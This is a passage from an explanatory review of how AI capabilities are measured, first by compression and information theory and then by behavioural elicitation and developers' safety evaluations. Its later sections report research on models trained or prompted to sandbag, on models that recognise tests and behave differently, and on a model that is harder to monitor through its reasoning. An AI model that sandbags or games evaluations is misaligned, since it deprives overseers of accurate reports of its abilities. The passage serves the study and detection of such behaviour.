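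*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers an explanation. Cross-entropy averages over all the text, but further training mainly needs the base model to give good answers a reasonable probability, which the paper calls coverage. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct solution, there is a 63% chance that 100 attempts will include at least one, which reinforcement learning can then reward. A model with slightly better cross-entropy might almost never produce a correct solution, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward.

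*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures how close 47 models come to the theoretical limit for lossy compression (compression that discards detail) on a large collection of web text. How close a model came to the limit predicted its scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions, such as keeping to a word count.

### Tests that ask for a short program or a hidden rule

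Yoran and colleagues asked models to compress data by writing the shortest program that outputs it. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, wrote correct programs for 44.7% of artificial sequences built from simple rules and 54.2% of short pieces of Wikipedia text. Its correct programs were on average 65% longer than the gzip version of the data for the artificial sequences and 94% longer for the Wikipedia text. In a sample of correct programs for real data from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, more than 95% only repeated the input.

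The researchers also trained a model on a million artificial sequences paired with their programs. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs averaging 56% of the length of gzip's output, but almost none of the real text, audio or DNA sequences. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper updates the C-test by using a language model as the universal machine. Programs are prompts, and a prompt's length is its codelength under the model, given the visible part of the sequence. For example, the hint "Month names reversed" has a length of 39 bits. The sequence's complexity also includes the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to work out the continuation. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proves that a related complexity, defined relative to a language model that answers without a chain of reasoning, can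 be computed in reasonable time.

Hernández-Orallo gave 51 sequences to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Difficulty, measured in bits, correlated with success at −0.79. The codelength of the visible terms alone correlated with success at −0.68, so much of difficulty's predictive power may come from how unusual the sequence looks. Each model's ability was defined as the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. Ability correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's index of general capability, though only ten models appeared in both.

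The choice of machine still affects the result. Fifty-one sequences passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B as the machine, but only 32 did with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and their difficulty was generally higher. The new test replaces an arbitrary abstract machine with one that reflects human language and culture. This makes the constant more meaningful but does not remove it.

### One average for thousands of skills

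The main objection to the compression view is that an average over a large body of text ranks models without saying which facts or skills any of them has. Two models could have the same bits per character even if one knew more law and the other more chemistry. Rare knowledge barely affects the average. Suppose that knowing a certain fact saves a model 20 bits at each of 100 mentions in a collection of 100 million characters. The total saving is 2,000 bits, or 0.00002 bits per character, which nobody would notice. (Epiplexity and bits per parameter instead count how much information a model has absorbed, but that total does not identify the facts either.)

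Supporters can reply that compression of a narrower collection of text measures narrower knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that compression of textbooks predicted scores on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, better than compression of web pages did (correlations of −0.93 and −0.89). We could even measure the codelength of one answer to one question, but someone would have to choose the questions, just as with a benchmark.

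Even a narrow collection of text mixes knowledge with style. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, trained small adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model on chatbot conversations about particular topics. An adapter for the right topic cut the compressed size of new conversations from 18% of the original to 9%. Adapters for the wrong topics cut it to 13%, so more than half of the saving came from features the conversations shared across topics.

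The number of bits is also a poor measure of their value. In another experiment, Rinberg and colleagues let a small Claude model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions while working on each problem. The ten one-bit answers closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models' scores on the easier benchmarks.

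## Counting the bits a model absorbed in training

Researchers can also count the bits needed to describe the model itself. If a short message is enough to rebuild a trained network, training cannot have put much information into it.

File size is a poor measure of how much a model absorbed in training. A network with 100 million parameters takes up 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits per parameter, before and after training. Before training, its weights are random numbers that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. If a developer then trains it on ten sentences, anyone can rebuild it from the seed, the training program and those sentences. Quantization, which rounds the weights, can shrink the file to 400 million bits at 4 bits per parameter, but the size still depends on the number of parameters and not on what the network learned.

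### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a learner with limited computing power can absorb from a dataset. They use a two-part code that sends a program and then the data. The best program within a time limit $T$ is

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $X$ is the whole dataset, treated as a random draw, and $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The set $\mathcal P_T$ contains the programs that can both calculate the probability of a dataset and generate a new one within $T$ steps. Epiplexity, $S_T(X)$, is the length of the best program. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, is the average number of bits still needed to encode the data with that program.

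Suppose one program is 100 bits long and leaves 900 bits of data to encode, for a total of 1,000. A slower program is 300 bits long and leaves 500, for a total of 800. If the time limit rules out the slower program, the data have an epiplexity of 100 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 900. If the limit is long enough to allow it, these become 300 and 500, because the slower program captures structure that looked like noise under the shorter limit.

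Four kinds of data show how the two quantities differ:

| Data of length $n$ bits | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random coin tosses | Very low | About $n$ |
| A repeated pattern, such as 010101… | Very low | Very low |
| Output of a secure pseudorandom generator | Very low | About $n$ |
| Ordinary text | High | High |

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is also low, because the seed and the program suffice to reproduce it. But if the generator is secure, no practical method can tell its output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, to practical algorithms), the time-bounded entropy is nearly $n$, the length of the output in bits, and the epiplexity is nearly constant.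 The proof relies on the assumption, standard in modern cryptography, that secure generators exist.

The time limit also explains how a program can learn a great deal without outside data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. With unlimited time, anyone could recreate its network by running the short training program, so the network's shortest description is tiny. An observer without enough time to run that program needs a much longer description.

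V-information also limits the observer, but its underlying V-entropy measures only how unpredictable the data remain. Finzi and colleagues point out that the limits on the observer apply to making predictions, not to finding a good predictor.

### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so researchers train neural networks and estimate how many bits the training put into them. The common estimate is the regret, the prequential codelength minus the final model's codelength for the same data:

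$$|P_M|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right]$$

Here $Z_i$ is a piece of training data, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the final model. This quantity is approximately the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss falls gradually over a long stretch of training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) likewise uses this area as the description length of a model, so a model that needs fewer examples counts as simpler.

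The estimate relies on the symmetry of information. Under this rule, the length of the model's shortest description equals the length of the shortest description of the data and model together, minus the length of the shortest description of the data given the model, up to small terms. But the codelengths in the formula are only upper limits on the last two lengths. If those lengths are 1,000 and 700 bits, the model takes 300 bits. If the actual codes take 1,050 and 950 bits, however, the estimate is only 100. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

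In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) call the estimate non-rigorous because it does not provide a message from which anyone could rebuild the model, and they propose a code that does.

### Sending the choice instead of the data

A prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, including details that hardly affect the final model. A model trained on a different random sample of web pages would probably be about as good. The requential code therefore describes a model trained on a substitute dataset that takes far fewer bits to send.

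It uses a teacher model, usually trained on real data, and a student model, which the sender wants to transmit. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the untrained student and the same random seed. They then repeat these steps:

1. The student generates a series of candidate batches of data. The shared seed ensures that the receiver can generate the same candidates.
2. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to choose a candidate, following a rule that makes the chosen batches as varied as if the teacher had generated them.
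3. The sender transmits the candidate's position in the series.
4. Both parties train their copies of the student on that batch.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. Under the simplest rule for step 2, the sender goes through the candidates in order and is more likely to accept one if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. If the two models agree completely, the sender can always accept the first candidate. The more they disagree, the further down the series the sender has to look, and the more bits it takes to send the position.

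With an efficient rule, the average cost of a batch is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution $Q$ and the student's distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left[\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right]$$

Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bits is at most this KL divergence plus $2\log_2(1+\mathrm{KL})+5.21$. The extra terms are negligible when each batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

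Suppose the teacher gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and the student gives it 80%. Using the student's predictions to encode tosses drawn from the teacher takes an average of 0.52 bits per toss. The divergence is only 0.05 bits per toss, so sending any suitable batch of tosses, instead of one particular batch, takes about nine-tenths fewer bits.

Finding the right candidate is usually impractical because the number of candidates the sender must examine grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the message's length without sending it. They draw batches directly from the teacher, train the student on them, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

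### How far trained models compress

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each, using two collections of web text and one of small images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Its total length stayed below 400 million bits, or 4 bits per parameter, on all three datasets. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 3.2-billion-bit model file, and even the loss-curve estimate was well above the requential code's length.

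They also trained language models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal ratio meant to give the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The requential code took about 1 bit per parameter, and this rate fell as the models grew.

Among models with up to a billion parameters, larger ones also needed fewer bits to match the smallest model's final loss on one collection of web text. This is because larger models learn more from each example and so need less guidance from the teacher. Averaging the predictions of several models also reduced the number of bits. However, larger models use more computation during coding. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models might compress further with the same amount of computation, so the results do not prove that larger models contain less information.

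A short code also limits how much a model can have overfitted its training data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, a standard theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected loss on new data}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's code in bits. With 100,000 examples, 95% certainty and a 1,000-bit code, the expected loss can exceed the training loss by at most 0.06. A 10,000-bit code raises that limit to 0.19.

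Qiu and colleagues applied a version of this theorem to language models. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was strongest after about one pass. After that, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, as we would expect if the model had begun to memorise the text.

### The order and type of data

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to test whether the order of data affects how much a model can learn from it. They trained models on chess games written in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which a model can work out by following the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to predict moves that would lead to it.

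With enough computation, putting the position first raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, meaning the games were harder to predict but the models learned more structure from them. With little computation, the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns that both formats shared.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model trained on each format on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples per task. The models were about equally accurate at solving difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was significantly more accurate at judging which side had the advantage, and by how much. This suggests it had learned more about chess positions. But a comparison of two formats is limited evidence, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

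In a comparison of 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random at the available level of computation, since exact pixel values are hard to predict. Even in text, structure made up only a small fraction of the total information.

For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters and data. With unlimited computation, these give a loss-curve estimate of

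$$S_\infty(X)=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal D^{1-\beta}$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the number of tokens in the dataset, and $\beta$ and $D_0$ describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for language and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Encoding the images as larger visual units instead of pixels raises the second figure to about 14 billion. Comparisons between text and images therefore depend partly on what counts as a token.

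These differences might explain why training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. In another comparison, an automatic method for choosing training text increased both epiplexity and scores on later tests, though this is again a correlation. Epiplexity would also be difficult to use directly as a training goal because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither prequential nor requential coding provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute.

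### What the requential code leaves out

The requential code describes the student, so to apply it to an existing model, researchers have to train a student to imitate that model, the teacher. The student may not match the teacher exactly. It might never learn a skill that rarely affects the teacher's output, and the length of its code would then not reflect that skill.

The code also never gets shorter during training. Suppose a student learns a list of telephone numbers early and later forgets them. The message still contains the choices that taught it the numbers. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a better code could remove this forgotten information. For now, the code's length is an upper limit on the information in the final student, and it may be much too high.

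### How many bits a parameter can hold

Other researchers use artificial data to measure capacity, the most information a network can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and used a randomly chosen pronoun. These details contained 47.6 bits per person. In a set of a million people, the names added about 7.3 bits each, bringing the total to about 55 million bits. They calculated how much a model had stored by using its loss on the names and details, ignoring predictable phrases such as "was born on".

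The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and applies when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. No model exceeded 2.3 bits. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Junk text had a larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two. Real training data also mix useful text with junk, so ordinary models may store far less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

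A model may be unable to use a fact it has stored. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored almost as many bits per parameter as models trained on many differently worded versions. But Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that models could memorise such fixed biographies word for word and still be almost completely unable to use the facts in other tasks.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used data with no meaning. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. They measured the amount memorised as the dataset's entropy minus the trained model's codelength for the dataset.

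Models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off, and the researchers took the maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. The average across models was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, an increase of only 9% for double the precision.

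Ordinary text is harder to analyse, because a model may predict a sentence well without having memorised it, for example by working out the answer to a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model being tested with a reference model, often a larger one trained on more data. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the model being tested needs 150, they count 50 bits as unintended memorisation. If the model being tested does no better than the reference, they count none. Once the training text exceeded the models' capacity, they memorised less about individual passages and began to predict new text better.

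Small changes in the experiment can greatly change the result. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. These are the main estimates:

| Source | What the estimate counts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Artificial facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, with 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
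| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | A message that rebuilds a compute-optimal student | About 1 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range for factual knowledge, and describes the estimate by Morris and colleagues as a refinement of the one by Allen-Zhu and Li. But the two experiments measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of random sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes in biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also have to learn the language of the biographies and connect each attribute to the right person, but this learning isn't counted.

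The capacity figures are lower limits, because better training might fit more into the same network. The requential figure is an upper limit on what training put into a particular student, including both general patterns and memorised details. A network could therefore be able to store 3.5 bits per parameter and still need only 1 bit per parameter to describe after ordinary training.

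## The behavioural view, on which the test is performance after a best effort to draw it out

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what people could get it to do, such as break into a company's network or help someone make a weapon. A developer could know exactly how many bits the model absorbed in training and still not know whether it can do these things. On the behavioural view, evaluators should try hard to get the model to do them, then report how well it did and how hard they tried.

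Developers already write their safety rules in terms of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, for GPT-6 Astra, meeting the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It is not obvious how to express either threshold in bits.

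Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, define capabilities in terms of behaviour. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If a reasonable prompt would work but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

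This definition excludes capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning. Evaluators who worry about people with access to the weights have to test for those too. They can then distinguish Models A and B from the opening example by reporting how many training examples each one needed, without using any information theory.

### What each method needs

Evaluators have several ways to raise a model's score:

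| Method | What the evaluator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Good guesses about what will make the model do its best | The right prompt may be hard to find |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Some correct answers | The model may not follow the examples |
| Tools, such as web search | Engineers who can connect them to the model | The tools may supply what the model lacks |
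| More computing per question | Money, and a way to recognise a good answer | The model may never produce one |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Permission to train the model, and good demonstrations | Poor demonstrations may hold the model back, and long training may teach it the skill |
| Reinforcement learning | Permission to train the model, and a way to grade its answers | If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward |

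Prompts can affect a model's answers in unexpected ways. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Extra attempts can also raise a score a lot. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts and a 72% chance in 12. The higher figures are relevant to an attacker who can check each attempt automatically, but someone who has to act on the first answer has a 10% chance of success.

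A model with tools such as web search can look up facts that its weights don't contain. Allowing this is fair if we want to know what people could do with the model, since they will have web search too, but it makes the score a poor measure of what the model itself knows.

### Models trained to hide a skill

To compare these methods, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. They put the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts for weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would not learn to give strong answers whenever it saw an extra sentence.

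The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

On the three tasks with longer answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise.

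The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised scores above Llama-7B's own level, but often left them far below the level the model reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. This is a problem for evaluators whose model may be better at the task than anyone who could write the demonstrations.

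After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics or one group of MMLU subjects, the models usually improved in the other areas too, even when each area had its own password.

In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, from which they should have had nothing to learn. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it means that training can weaken the lock without supplying good answers.

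The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can grade answers but not write them. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few correct answers to learn from.

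Fine-tuning may create a lock that is unusually easy to remove, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models on a toy task with the password in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. They also warn that a strong skill may be easier to find in their models than in ordinary ones, because they deliberately trained their models to perform well with the password.

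Hofstätter and colleagues built a more robust lock using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the activations behind an unwanted output. They compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both the older kind of locked model and the new one, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the new models, so an evaluator who tried only prompting and steering would have wrongly concluded that the models could not code. Combining methods seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

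*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a method for countering sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. The method requires access to the model's internals. The researchers compared the connections among attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and switched off the heads whose connections changed most. This recovered more of the hidden capability and hardly affected the models' performance when they were not sandbagging. It also improved existing methods based on prompting and fine-tuning.

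### Recovering a skill without detecting the deception

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who didn't know this. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

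The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 demonstrations, and it classified two of the five correctly.

Yet fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The blue team still struggled because the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

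Whether training elicited a skill or taught it matters less to someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become, because the higher score is the relevant one in either case. The distinction matters more for predicting how much effort an attacker would need. Researchers have proposed excess description length to help tell the two apart.

The demonstration also had to come from a task on which the model was sandbagging, because training on tasks it was already doing honestly did not stop it from sandbagging on others. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen improvements spread between subjects, but their models had been underperforming in all of them.

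### How laboratories and institutes test models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, combines automatic tests with exercises for people. For tests on which refusals might lower the score, Anthropic often used an earlier "helpful-only" version trained without safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. These are some of the biology results:

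| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Human experts averaged 0.221 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 would cause "low concern" |
| Biology experts' rating of the help they received | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's |

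Anthropic plans to drop the screening test, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in reality.

In another exercise, teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists', and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. The same model can therefore be more dangerous when used by someone who already knows the subject.

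Anthropic weighs all this evidence together and treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 remains below Anthropic's higher biology threshold but asks what number would have crossed it.

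OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biology evaluations for the company's High and Critical levels, and another set for Critical cybersecurity. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes some of the more exploratory tests. One, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis.

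Outside testers also receive versions with fewer safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. In biology, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump. It had access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, switched off cybersecurity safeguards for the tests in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and had the models look for one by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth,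 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one group, and also covers cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. The company also sets alert thresholds as early warnings. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the cybersecurity alert threshold.

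Evaluators report these results as shares of tasks completed, experts' ratings and estimates of working time, not in bits. Bio-Probe would be the easiest to convert to bits, because the model answers with a probability, which log loss would turn directly into a codelength.

### What a low score leaves open

A model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of it, but if it fails, the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt or given up too soon. A behavioural score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, just as a probe's estimate is only a lower bound on mutual information.

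A model may also fail by chance. If it fails 12 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the method the evaluator used to draw out the performance, and a better method might work every time.

Developers can respond by acting before they have proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published before Astra's release, said that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. OpenAI had also applied its High-level biology safeguards to *ChatGPT agent* without definitive evidence that the system met the threshold. This is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. But no amount of testing can rule out a capability, so someone still has to decide how much effort is enough.

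Very high scores cause a different problem, because they leave little or no room to measure further improvement. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Such scores can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators can write harder tests, although two models have already solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network so far.

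A high score on a saturated test can also be hard to interpret. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people.

### Models that suspect a test

Drawing out a model's best performance becomes much harder if the model recognises the test and tries to do badly. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently when they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

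Anthropic found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 in its monitoring. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A score below chance might reveal that a model is sandbagging. Someone who knows nothing should score at chance on average on a multiple-choice test, so someone who reliably scores below chance must know enough to avoid the right answers. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested it on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the method would not have detected them.

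Fine-tuning is a stronger response, because it doesn't require the evaluator to notice that anything is wrong. But Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. Fine-tuning also requires correct demonstrations, which may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

### Comparing effort

If a low score means only that the evaluators' methods failed, readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried. Taylor and colleagues report person-hours, while Greenblatt and colleagues report the number of demonstrations. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reports ten business days of access, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. These measures differ too much to show which evaluators tried hardest.

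Even the number of attempts varies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices and finds that some results count a success in any of 5 attempts, while others allow 12. Some biology questions are instead scored on the consensus of 32 answers, which can hide a skill that counting any success would reveal. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 90% of the time, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts, but the consensus will almost always be wrong.

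Evaluators could make their results easier to compare by publishing scores at several levels of effort, such as after 1, 10 and 100 demonstrations or attempts. Excess description length could measure the training part of that effort in bits, but not the days spent looking for a better prompt.

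## Can bits tell a hidden capability from an absent one?

In the opening example, Model A needed one training example and Model B needed thousands. A training example can be a single letter or a page of worked mathematics, so the number of examples is an inconsistent measure of how much training a model needed. Excess description length (EDL) measures the same contrast in bits.

Donoway and colleagues calculate EDL from an ordinary fine-tuning run. They take the prequential codelength of the training answers, in which the model predicts each answer before training on it, and subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

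$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after $i-1$ examples, $\theta^*$ is the final model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average codelength on new examples from the same source.

Suppose a model needs 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits for four answers in turn, and the final model needs 1 bit for each new answer. The four answers took 12 bits and the final model would need 4, so the EDL is 8 bits.

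Anything the model can already predict adds nothing to this figure, so EDL measures what the model still had to learn. Here are four imaginary models, each trained on 2,000 examples:

| Model before training | Bits per answer, before and after | How the codelength fell | EDL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already does the task | 1 and 1 | It did not need to | 0 |
| Has the capability but does not show it | 8 and 1 | Within two examples | 8 |
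| Lacks the capability | 8 and 1 | Steadily over the whole run | About 7,000 |
| Lacks the capability, and training fails | 8 and 8 | It never fell | 0 |

The second and third models start and end with the same performance, and only EDL distinguishes them. But the first and last models both have an EDL of zero, for opposite reasons, so EDL is meaningless unless we also know how well the model performed at the start and at the end.

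Surplus description length needs a target loss, whereas EDL uses the loss the model actually reached, so researchers can calculate it for any dataset. EDL is still estimated from a loss curve, and Qiu and colleagues call such estimates non-rigorous. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved for the regret does not apply to EDL, because models tend to do better on their training labels than on new ones, which usually makes EDL smaller than the regret.

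EDL also depends on how the engineer trains the model. If the engineer trains on all four answers at once, the model encodes each of them before it has learned anything. At 8 bits each, they take 32 bits, and the EDL is 28 bits instead of 8, even if the final model is equally good. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence a feature, since some training procedures extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same procedure for every model in a comparison.

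### Random labels, rare questions and many concepts

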